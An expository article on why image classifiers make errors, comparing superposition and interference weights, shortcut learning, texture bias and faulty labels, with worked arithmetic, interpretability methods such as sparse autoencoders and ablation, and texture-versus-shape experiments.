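# Superposition, shortcut learning and texture bias as causes of errors in image classifiers

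## The four explanations and the terms they use

An image classifier is a program that gives an image a label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire truck". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behavior comes from millions of numerical weights that training adjusts using labeled examples. Researchers have explained their errors in four main ways. The network may represent more properties of the image in a layer than the layer can keep separate (superposition). It may follow a rule that works on the training images but fails on others (shortcut learning). It may rely on surface pattern where a person would rely on shape (texture bias). Or the dataset may have faults, such as wrong labels.

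Much of this research used networks that are small and old by current standards, but visual errors persist in the newest models. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but 73% of the wrong answers were classed as visual perception errors, and extra reasoning time helped far less with visual perception than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures on a different set of visual tasks to perception. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight of the models first tested failed the same 16% of 2,876 items in each of three runs. *Humanity’s First Exam* kept only questions that some model had already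 got wrong, so its 73% describes a selected set. Counts like these also don't identify the mechanism behind the errors. A plain classifier is better for studying that mechanism because it has far fewer steps between pixel and label.

### From pixels to class scores

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted under the entries of WordNet, a lexical database of English. It held 14,197,122 images in August 2014. "Trained on ImageNet" usually refers to the 1,000-class subset used in the annual challenge, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. The organizers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid crowd workers to check them. Each image has only one official label, even if it shows a desk with a laptop and a mug. To reduce this problem, the challenge ranks entries by top-5 error, which counts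 an answer as correct if the official label is among the five highest-ranked guesses.

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, won the challenge in 2014. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) reports a top-5 error of 6.67% from averaging seven networks over 144 crops of each picture, and 10.07% from one network with one crop. InceptionV1 is long out of date as a classifier, but it matters here because interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a network compute, went through it neuron by neuron. It has around 10,000 unique neurons by the count of the online journal Distill, few enough for a group to attempt this.

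InceptionV1 receives a picture as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers in all. A neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of a patch of 7 × 7 pixels and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. The result is the neuron's activation. The layer has 64 such sets of weights and applies each set across the whole picture. Later layers do the same to the outputs of earlier ones. The grid shrinks while the number of different neurons at each position grows, until there are 7 × 7 positions with 1,024 activations each. Averaging each neuron's activations over all positions gives 1,024 numbers, which form the activation vector **h**, a point in 1,024-dimensional space.

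The last layer turns **h** into a score for each class c:

z_c = **w**_c · **h** + b_c

The weights **w**_c are the readout for class c, and b_c is a constant. A final step, the softmax, converts the 1,000 scores into positive numbers that add up to one. It preserves their order, so the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The network therefore makes an error only when a wrong class has a higher score than the right one.

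### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "curved edge", "fur" or "grass". Vision researchers also use the word for visible attributes of an object. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) avoids confusion by calling those attributes "cues". Fur visible in a photograph is a cue, and it is also a feature if the network represents it.

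There is no settled definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They use the last one and concede that it is slightly circular. The choice of definition affects whether a layer counts as holding "more features than dimensions".

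The usual working assumption goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Each feature i has a fixed direction **v**_i in the layer's activation space, and the activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of those directions:

**h** = Σ a_i **v**_i

The number a_i is the strength of feature i in the picture. In a picture of a cow in a meadow, a_i would be large for "grass" and zero for "wheel". Only this last sum is linear, since the network computes each a_i from the pixels through many nonlinear layers.

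A later layer can measure feature j by projecting **h** onto **v**_j. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write out the result, which for directions of length one is

**v**_j · **h** = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (**v**_j · **v**_i)

The first term is the quantity the layer needs. The second is interference, the effect of other active features on the reading of feature j because their directions overlap with its own. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, every product **v**_j · **v**_i is zero and there is no interference.

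A space of d dimensions can contain at most d directions at right angles to each other. A layer with d dimensions is in superposition when it represents more than d features, so that some of their directions must overlap, and later layers can still approximately recover the strength of each feature. Stevinson and colleagues give class scores as an easy case. ResNet-18, a widely used classifier, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, so its readout vectors cannot all be at right angles. That argument doesn't apply to InceptionV1, which has 1,024 dimensions for its 1,000 classes. The case for superposition in InceptionV1 depends on its layers representing many properties besides the classes, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

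### Why sparse features fit

Three features in a plane illustrate the trade-off. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. If feature 1 is active alone at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, which recovers all three strengths exactly from two dimensions. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, each has a reading of 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the directions cancel, so **h** is zero and no feature can be recovered.

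So packing causes little interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and few are active at once. High dimensions also help, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with d. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions have a typical overlap of about 1/√1,024, or 0.03. If ten other features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps have random signs, the interference adds up to roughly 0.1, which is small compared with a true reading of 1. If a thousand are active, the interference is about as large as the reading.

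Networks can also filter out some of the noise. In Elhage and colleagues' toy network, a matrix W compresses a list of feature strengths **x** into a shorter vector **h** = W**x**, and a second step recovers the list as ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**). A negative value in **b** slightly lowers the corresponding reading before ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so weak false readings are removed too.

All of this holds for inputs that resemble the training data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model's answer changes but the correct answer does not. Stevinson and colleagues point out that an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produce, and that the argument from sparsity does not apply to those combinations.

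### Polysemantic neurons

A neuron is one axis of the activation space, and a feature direction does not have to lie along an axis. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in InceptionV1, number 55 in block 4e, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They generated images that activate the neuron strongly and found whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property common to all of them. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

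The forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* argues that polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, are not in themselves evidence of superposition, though people often treat them that way. Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, but this can also happen without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the feature directions are at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere, and rotating the axes separates them perfectly. Under superposition no rotation can do that, because there are more features than dimensions. The post lists other causes of polysemanticity, while allowing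 that superposition probably accounts for a substantial share of it. A polysemantic neuron alone therefore doesn't prove that features interfere, let alone that interference caused a wrong prediction.

### Sparse autoencoders

If single neurons are unreliable guides to features, researchers need another way to find the directions. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. The classifier's own weights stay fixed throughout. In its common form an SAE takes three steps:

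1. Encode: **u** = W_enc(**h** − **b**_dec) + **b**_enc. This gives one number for each dictionary item, and there are usually several times as many items as **h** has dimensions.
2. Sparsify: **f** = ReLU(**u**), which sets negative entries to zero. Some versions keep only the k largest entries, or only those above a threshold.
3. Decode: **ĥ** = W_dec **f** + **b**_dec. Each column **d**_i of W_dec is a direction, so **ĥ** is a constant plus the sum Σ f_i **d**_i.

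Training adjusts the weights to make the error ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² small. The plain ReLU version also adds a penalty λ Σ f_i, which pushes most entries of **f** to zero, and holds the columns of W_dec to length one. The number λ sets the balance between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity.

The decoded sum has the same form as **h** = Σ a_i **v**_i, and researchers hope that f_i estimates a_i and **d**_i estimates **v**_i. In a toy network, the experimenter chose the true features and can check. For a photograph, the true features are unknown, and the SAE is trained only to reconstruct **h** accurately and sparsely, so it may not recover them. A researcher can still use the SAE for an experiment called ablation, which involves subtracting f_i **d**_i from **h** and running the remaining layers to see whether the prediction changes.

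### Shortcuts, texture and faulty data

The other explanations start from the training data. A spurious correlation is a statistical link in that data between a class and a cue that does not define the class. In the standard example, most photographs of cows also show grass.

The link becomes a shortcut when the network bases its decision rule on it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned to classify by position instead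 of shape. An ordinary test set could not have exposed this, because its images come from the same source as the training images and contain the same misleading link.

Texture bias is a tendency to classify by surface pattern when texture and shape point to different classes. The best-known image, from the 2018 paper by Geirhos and colleagues, shows a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A standard network labels it "Indian elephant". In that paper, a texture is a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture full of bottles counts as a texture even though a single bottle is a shape.

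Whether texture bias is a fault depends on the setting. A classifier that recognizes elephants by their skin will be right about nearly every real photograph of an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) accept that texture can be enough for many recognition tasks, and say the problem is ignoring other defining attributes, such as shape, altogether. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, make the same point by varying the probability that an object's texture matches its label during training. Texture becomes a shortcut when that probability is high in training and the texture later stops matching the label. A measured preference for texture therefore doesn't by itself show that a classifier has learned a shortcut.

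A dataset artifact is a fault or regularity in a dataset that causes errors or makes correct answers count as errors. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common among some hospitals' patients than others'. Here the artifact created a spurious correlation, which the network used as a shortcut. A wrong label, by contrast, can make the benchmark count a correct answer as an error, and then there is nothing inside the network to explain.

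### Four different questions

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a cow on a beach "camel". One explanation concerns the training data, in which camels may have mostly stood on sand, so that a rule based on sand scored well. A second concerns which cues the network learned, since with the same data it could have learned humps and horns and ignored the ground. Shortcut learning and texture bias are both explanations of this second kind, and sand is itself a texture. The third, superposition, concerns how the network stores what it learned. The direction for sand may overlap with the direction for humps, so that a beach raises the reading for humps even when there is no hump. The fourth concerns the readout, which may give sand a large positive weight in the score for "camel". Park and colleagues treat learned features and readout as separable, and in some of their experiments they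 freeze a network and train only a new readout.

The four explanations can all be true of the same photograph, so evidence for one seldom counts against another. Feature-reliance errors and interference errors are more clearly distinct. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a photograph "camel" because sand raised the camel score. This is a feature-reliance error if sand raised the score because it predicted camels in training. It is an interference error if sand raised the score only because two directions overlap, and the overlap brought no benefit in training. Both errors produce the same label, so telling them apart requires splitting the score into the contributions of individual features. Comparison is also harder because research on superposition and research on shortcuts mostly concern different mistakes. Most of the evidence that superposition causes wrong predictions concerns adversarial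 attacks, while most of the evidence that shortcuts cause them concerns ordinary images. The evidence that superposition exists comes largely from toy networks and from studies of neurons and features.

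## What each explanation predicts about a single wrong answer

Substituting **h** ≈ Σ a_i **v**_i into the class score z_c = **w**_c · **h** + b_c shows what each feature contributes:

z_c ≈ b_c + Σ a_i (**w**_c · **v**_i)

Each active feature's contribution to the score for class c is its strength a_i times the overlap between its direction and the class's readout vector. Only the strength changes from picture to picture, because both vectors stay fixed after training.

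Whether a wrong class c beats the right class y depends on the difference between their scores:

z_c − z_y ≈ (b_c − b_y) + Σ a_i (**w**_c − **w**_y) · **v**_i

A feature can cause an error by raising the wrong class's score or lowering the correct class's score. A feature that raises both scores equally doesn't change which of the two is higher.

There is no ReLU between **h** and the class scores, so weak false readings aren't filtered out at this step, and any interference still present in **h** passes directly into the scores. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a filter can matter in an extreme case, where two features share a single dimension. As the features become sparser, a readout with a ReLU recovers almost all the variation in both, while every purely linear readout misses at least half the variation in each. A classifier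 can still tolerate a good deal of noise, because it only has to get the order of the scores right.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) decomposed a trained ImageNet classifier's scores this way in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. For each class, they multiplied the 2,048 activations by their readout weights and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the training images of that class vary most. The components' contributions add up exactly to the class score. One component of "hummingbird" corresponded to bird feeders, and the classifier answered "hummingbird" for photographs of a feeder with no bird. The decomposition shows which cue raised the score, but it can't show superposition, because principal components are always at right angles to each other and never outnumber the dimensions.

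### One large overlap

Suppose a layer has two dimensions. The readout for "tiger" is (1, 0), and the network answers "tiger" when the score is above 0.5. The direction for "grass" is (0.6, 0.8). A photograph of an empty meadow activates only "grass", at strength 1. The "tiger" score is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the network answers "tiger".

Suppose the tigers in the training photographs stood on grass. If bushes half hide one tiger, the tiger feature, with direction (1, 0), might reach a strength of only 0.3, which is below the threshold. The grass lifts the score to 0.9, so the answer is still right. Training favored the overlap between the grass and tiger features because it lowered the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The overlap is therefore a shortcut, and the wrong answer on the empty meadow is a feature-reliance error.

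Now suppose no tiger in training ever stood on grass. The wrong answer on the empty meadow is then an interference error. The overlap never helped, and it exists because the layer has too few dimensions. Say the layer also stores "water", with direction (0.6, −0.8), which makes three features in two dimensions. Changing the readout doesn't help. The readout (0.8, −0.6) reads grass at zero and the tiger feature at 0.8, but it reads water at 0.96, so the classifier would mistake lakes for tigers. With a third dimension, each feature could have its own axis, and training could bring the grass reading down to zero.

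The overlap and the score are both 0.6 in each version, so someone who had only the network's weights could not tell which version was true. The versions differ in the training data or, equivalently, in how the training loss would have changed without the overlap.

A single interfering overlap as large as 0.6 should be uncommon for features that were common in training. If the training set had contained many meadows without tigers, each would have produced a false "tiger", and training would have reduced the overlap or moved it to a pair of features where it caused less error. Such an overlap can persist more easily if grass was rare in training.

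### Many small overlaps

Each small overlap adds little to the training loss, so training is less likely to remove it. Suppose ten unrelated features each overlap the tiger readout by 0.08, and a picture activates all ten at strength 1. The tiger score is then 0.8, and the network again outputs "tiger". Removing one, two or three of the features lowers the score to 0.72, 0.64 or 0.56, and the output stays the same. It changes only when a fourth is removed, which lowers the score to 0.48. In the meadow example, removing the single feature "grass" lowers the score from 0.6 to zero.

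This example assumes that all ten overlaps have the same sign. If the signs were random, at least nine of the ten would have to be positive for the total to pass 0.5, which has a probability of 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, this could happen with any of the 999 wrong classes. But the wrong class must also score higher than the right class, whose own features are usually active, and that is harder than passing a fixed threshold. So errors of this kind are possible on ordinary photographs, but they depend on chance.

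*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes how an attack could deliberately turn on many interfering features by a small amount each, so that together they exceed the margin that normally suppresses false readings. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to count the active features in the last stage of ResNet-18. The average rose from about 126 on clean images to 351 after an attack that adjusts the image in many steps, but only to 128 after a simpler one-step attack. The one-step attack generally succeeds less often, which may account for part of the gap. The count also includes features that add nothing to the winning score, so it is only a rough guide to how many features caused the error.

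### Interference weights

In the tiger example, we asked whether the training loss would have been lower or higher without the overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, uses almost the same test to sort the connections inside a network. When features are packed into a small layer, the connections between them have to share space too. The effective connection from one feature to another through such a layer is called a virtual weight. The overlap **w**_c · **v**_i is one such weight, from feature i to the score of class c. An interference weight is a virtual weight that exists only as a by-product of the packing.

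Their toy model is the network described earlier that compresses a list of features and then recovers it. It has 100 features and 20 dimensions, and each feature is present in 2% of inputs. Multiplying out its two steps gives

**x**′ = ReLU(U**x** + **b**), with U = WᵀW

U is a table of 100 × 100 virtual weights. The task is to return every feature unchanged, so the useful weights are the 100 on the diagonal, which connect each feature to itself. The other 9,900 should ideally be zero, but they can't all be zero while the diagonal stays intact, because all 100 features have to pass through 20 dimensions.

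Olah and colleagues offer two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between each weight and its ideal value. The second uses the change in loss, ΔL, when a single weight is deleted. The weight is useful if ΔL is positive and interference otherwise. In their tests, they counted a weight as useful when ΔL was greater than 0.0001.

The deletion test gives the expected result for the tiger. If tigers stood on grass in training, deleting the overlap raises the training loss, and if they never did, the loss falls or stays the same. By this definition, a shortcut is a useful weight, even if it later causes many errors on other photographs. The test measures only how a weight affected the network's performance in training, not whether a person would accept the reason.

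Olah and colleagues also trained a second copy of the toy model from a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the useful weights matched perfectly, while the interference weights became more structured but still did not match.

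In this simple model, a weight's size is a fair guide to whether it is useful, but this depends on the task. The researchers built a harder model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, that has to compute new quantities from its inputs instead of copying them. In that model, useful and interfering weights overlap in size, so discarding the small ones no longer works. Deleting weights one by one is also far too slow for a large network. The researchers tried faster measures, such as a weight's average effect or how often it is active, which were better at keeping the few most valuable weights than at finding every useful one. They describe all of these results as preliminary and advise low confidence in them.

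*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) includes a further test on a model of this type with 128 × 128 virtual weights. The test deleted many weights together, because deleting them one at a time ignores how they interact. Deleting the weights that one method ranked worst made the model perform better than it had intact. This supports the idea that some of these weights do harm.

### From toy models to trained networks

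Most work on interference weights in trained networks concerns language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extracted features from an 18-layer language model with a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but imitates a layer's computation instead of rewriting its activations. Many of the largest virtual weights had no obvious meaning. For example, a feature that promotes the names of games had strong connections to unrelated concepts. The researchers then tracked 1,000 features across about 150 million tokens (pieces of text). Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant share connected two features that were never active together.

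They say this suggests interference but doesn't prove it, since rarer text might have activated both. It also shows how an interference weight can be harmless. If grass never appears in any photograph, its overlap with "tiger" causes no errors.

Turner, a co-author of the 2025 note, later ran the deletion test on a real network. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and expanded it into about 331 million virtual weights. In one example, the correct continuation of "ACETYLCHOLIN" is "E", but the largest direct virtual weight from the last piece, "IN", raises the score of "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, this weight can only do harm. It caused no error here because the model's other paths outweighed it.

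Effectiveness, meaning how much a weight changes the model's output on real text, separated useful weights from harmful ones better than size did, since both kinds came in all sizes. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly useful, and the strongest useful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% while raising the loss by about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. But nearly half of a random sample of weights helped on average, so there was no small, clean set of useful weights left to interpret.

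The separation therefore carries over in part. In a small trained network, researchers can show that a particular weight does harm, but they have no efficient way to sort all the weights, even when the network has one layer. The results also suggest that a single interference weight seldom decides an answer on ordinary inputs, which fits the argument that training removes large, harmful overlaps. The test measures an average over the training data. Turner and colleagues note that one weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so the average doesn't show what caused a particular mistake.

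The closest equivalent for images shows how easily the two causes can be confused. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) used transcoders on vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. They corrected each virtual weight for interference by multiplying it by how often its two features are active together. To test the correction on 50 ImageNet classes, they replaced each class's ten top-ranked features with their average activation. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22 when features were ranked by corrected weights, but only to 0.48 when they were ranked by uncorrected weights. This would be expected if many large uncorrected weights were interference, but a valid cue that is rare would show the same pattern.

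To find shortcuts, the same researchers looked for features with a large weight toward a class and low co-activation with it, such as "bird feeder" for hummingbirds and "graffiti" for freight cars. But the correction treats features with this same profile as interference. We know the feeder is a shortcut because Neuhaus and colleagues found feeders in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs and parts of feeders in another 15%. Chen and colleagues had measured co-activation on a mixture of three datasets to avoid the bias of any one of them, so a cue that was common in training could look rare. Without a count from the training data, a large weight with low co-activation could indicate either a shortcut or interference.

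### Signatures and their weak points

The same sum also describes errors from texture reliance and wrong labels. Suppose a classifier labels a striped sofa "tiger". The stripes add a large amount to the tiger score, and the sofa's outline contributes too little to outweigh it. Stripes accompanied tigers throughout training, so this is a feature-reliance error, as in the meadow example, but a different change to the picture corrects it, namely putting a plain cover on the sofa. When the label is wrong, as when a photograph of a tiger is filed under "lion", the tiger features raise the tiger score as usual.

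Training co-occurrence is the most informative sign, because shortcuts and interference are defined in terms of it. Checking for it requires access to the training data and a good description of the feature, and its absence is hard to prove. Finding it isn't enough to establish a shortcut, since Chen and colleagues found concepts that often accompany a class but have little weight in its score. An overlap can also be partly useful and partly a by-product of crowding, and then neither "shortcut" nor "interference" fits neatly.

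The number of features contributing to an error is weaker evidence of its cause than the tiger arithmetic suggests. One rare feature with a large overlap can produce interference alone, and a shortcut can be spread over many features. Ameisen and colleagues often found several features with similar roles in a single computation and had to treat them as a group. Removing a shortcut from an image model can also take many deletions. Waterbirds is a dataset in which waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds on land, so models trained on it learn to use the background. Chen and colleagues removed every feature that was important for only one of the two backgrounds. Accuracy on waterbirds shown on land rose from 0.48 to 0.71, while removing the same number of randomly chosen active features cut it to 0.22. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) also reports a significant gain in worst-group accuracy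 on Waterbirds after removing background-related components of CLIP. The cause of these errors is clear because the dataset was built with this correlation, even though no single deletion fixed them.

Another problem with ablation is that the deleted feature may capture only part of what the network uses. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its original strength, rather than to zero, before the output changed. Neuhaus and colleagues subtracted the positive contributions of the components they had marked as spurious, then measured how well the classifier's confidence separated real members of a class from pictures that showed only the misleading cue. The score rose from 0.630 to 0.763, a real improvement but still well short of the perfect score of 1. ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. The researchers consider some of that loss desirable, because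 some cropped test images don't show the labeled object at all, and the classifier had been using the shortcut to get the expected label. Ablation provides better evidence about the cause when the researcher also measures the training loss, as in the work on interference weights.

Editing an image is better for identifying the cue behind an error than the cause. In both versions of the tiger example, removing the grass from the meadow corrects the error. Edits can also mislead, since a mask cut to fit an object still shows its shape and a rectangular one hides much of the scene. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore looked for real photographs that contained only the suspect cue. *SpurLens* (2025) also uses real photographs, comparing pictures of an object with and without its usual surroundings. Simple classifiers trained on the vision component of newer multimodal models, which handle both images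 and text, showed an average accuracy gap of around 6% between the two sets. Such comparisons avoid editing artifacts, but the photographs may differ in more than the cue.

Two networks trained from different random seeds may make the same mistake because they share a shortcut or because the same features overlap in both, so agreement across seeds is not a clean test between the two explanations. In the toy model, interference weights differ from copy to copy, but that model's features occur independently, so nothing in the data determines which of them overlap. Real visual features are correlated. Stevinson and colleagues found that models trained on similar data develop similar interference. In their synthetic setting, the share of attacks that also worked on another model rose from 5% to 98% as the two models' feature arrangements converged. Elhage and colleagues had already remarked that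 superposition could arguably predict such transfer.

Not every network learns every shortcut. Neuhaus and colleagues showed that four different classifiers gave the same wrong answer to their example photographs, but they had chosen those photographs because the classifiers agreed. Of the 625 top candidates for "hummingbird", 77 contained no hummingbird but were labelled as one by all four classifiers. This shows that the shortcut isn't limited to one network, but it doesn't measure how often networks agree.

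Testing a wider model gives only weak evidence about whether interference caused an error. The wider network may use the extra room to store more features and stay just as crowded, so an error caused by interference could remain. Extra width could also help a network learn a better cue and drop a shortcut, which could remove an error that interference didn't cause.

The table gives the typical pattern for a clear case of each explanation.

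| Signature | Interference | Shortcut | Texture reliance | Wrong label | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing features | Often many small ones | Often one, or a few related ones | One or more texture features | Features of the object shown | Weak: shortcuts can be spread out, and one large overlap can interfere |
| Co-occurrence with the predicted class in training | None that helped | Frequent | Frequent | Frequent, and rightly so | Strongest, but needs the training data |
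| Editing the image | Often no single visible change corrects it | Removing the cue corrects it | Changing the surface pattern corrects it | Removing the object changes a correct answer | Good for finding the cue, weak for finding the cause |
| Ablation | Takes several removals; training loss falls or stays the same | Takes one or a few removals; training loss rises | As for a shortcut, with texture features | Turns a correct answer into a wrong one | Moderate; better if the training loss is measured too |
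| Added width | Error can disappear | Error tends to remain | Error tends to remain | Counted error remains | Weak: extra room may hold more features |
| Different random seeds | Errors differ, unless the data fix the overlaps | Errors mostly agree | Errors mostly agree | Counted errors agree | Weak: similar data can produce similar overlaps |

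## Experiments that pit texture against shape

In most photographs, shape and texture point to the same class. A cat has a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a correct answer doesn't show which of the two the network used. In their 2018 paper, Geirhos and colleagues separated shape from texture with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

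The experiments tested four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the family to which InceptionV1 and ResNet belong. On simpler tests with black silhouettes and line drawings, the networks did far worse than people. But networks tend to fail on any picture that looks very different from their training photographs, so those results might have had little to do with shape. This is less of a concern with cue-conflict images, which look more like photographs.

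The researchers used a style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 cue-conflict images. The source pictures were 48 textures and 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bottle, knife and truck. All four networks had classified every source picture correctly, so they could recognize both cues when shown them separately. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favored neither shape nor texture.

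The standard measure, shape bias, is n_s / (n_s + n_t), where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t is the number that match the texture. People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, InceptionV1 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. In a later test on nearly the same images, a ResNet-50's answers matched the shape 11.7% of the time and the texture 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. The other 40% of its answers matched neither.

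### Where the preference comes from

Networks may favor texture because classifying ImageNet images doesn't require much else. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from small patches. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, it still reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Replacing the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting stops texture from predicting the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. However, its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. A ResNet-50 trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet reached 76.7%.

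Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the cause of texture bias in ordinary training. They first tested whether CNNs have trouble learning shape, using large letters made of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

Data augmentation, the random alteration of pictures during training, had the largest effect. The standard recipe trains on a random crop of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, which may show an animal's fur but not its outline. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Color distortion, blur, noise and larger crops, applied more often and over a longer training run, raised it to 62.2%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

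The training objective mattered less. A ResNet-50 that learned its features by predicting how far a picture was rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on class labels. A network trained with SimCLR, which teaches it to match differently altered versions of the same picture, reached 37.0%. But a network trained on labels with SimCLR's alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of SimCLR's gain.

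Hermann and colleagues also froze texture-biased networks and trained new linear readouts to classify the shape in cue-conflict images. The readout from ResNet-50's last convolutional layer was right 66.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The network therefore represents much shape information that its own classifications don't reflect.

### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes three objections to the cue-conflict design. The "texture" often includes color and pieces of contour, so a boat painted with a chair texture contains recognizable bits of chair. The texture also fills the background, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. And the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased their answers toward shape.

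They argued that when cues conflict, a network can follow one because it is conspicuous, even if the network doesn't need that cue on ordinary pictures. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy the network kept. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed color by converting the pictures to grayscale.

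The test used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. Each of the twenty people tested saw only one version of any photograph and answered by clicking on written names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
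| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with weakened texture but only 28% on images with weakened local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this reliance. They also found that networks trained on medical images depended more on color, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

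I think part of the disagreement is about words.

Geirhos and colleagues defined texture in a way that includes a picture full of bottles, while Burgert and colleagues would count the contour of each bottle as local shape. Both results fit a network that relies on small-scale structure and makes little use of the overall outline.

Burgert and colleagues note that their alterations weaken a cue without removing it and can add artifacts. To check for artifacts, they drew the grid lines from a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone cut the basic ResNet-50's score to 0.54, and full shuffling cut it to 0.07. The lines therefore lower the score substantially but don't explain the whole effect. Another limit they list is that some training recipes include alterations that resemble the test. For example, the modern ResNet-50 recipe erases random parts of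 pictures, which may have made that network less sensitive to shuffling.

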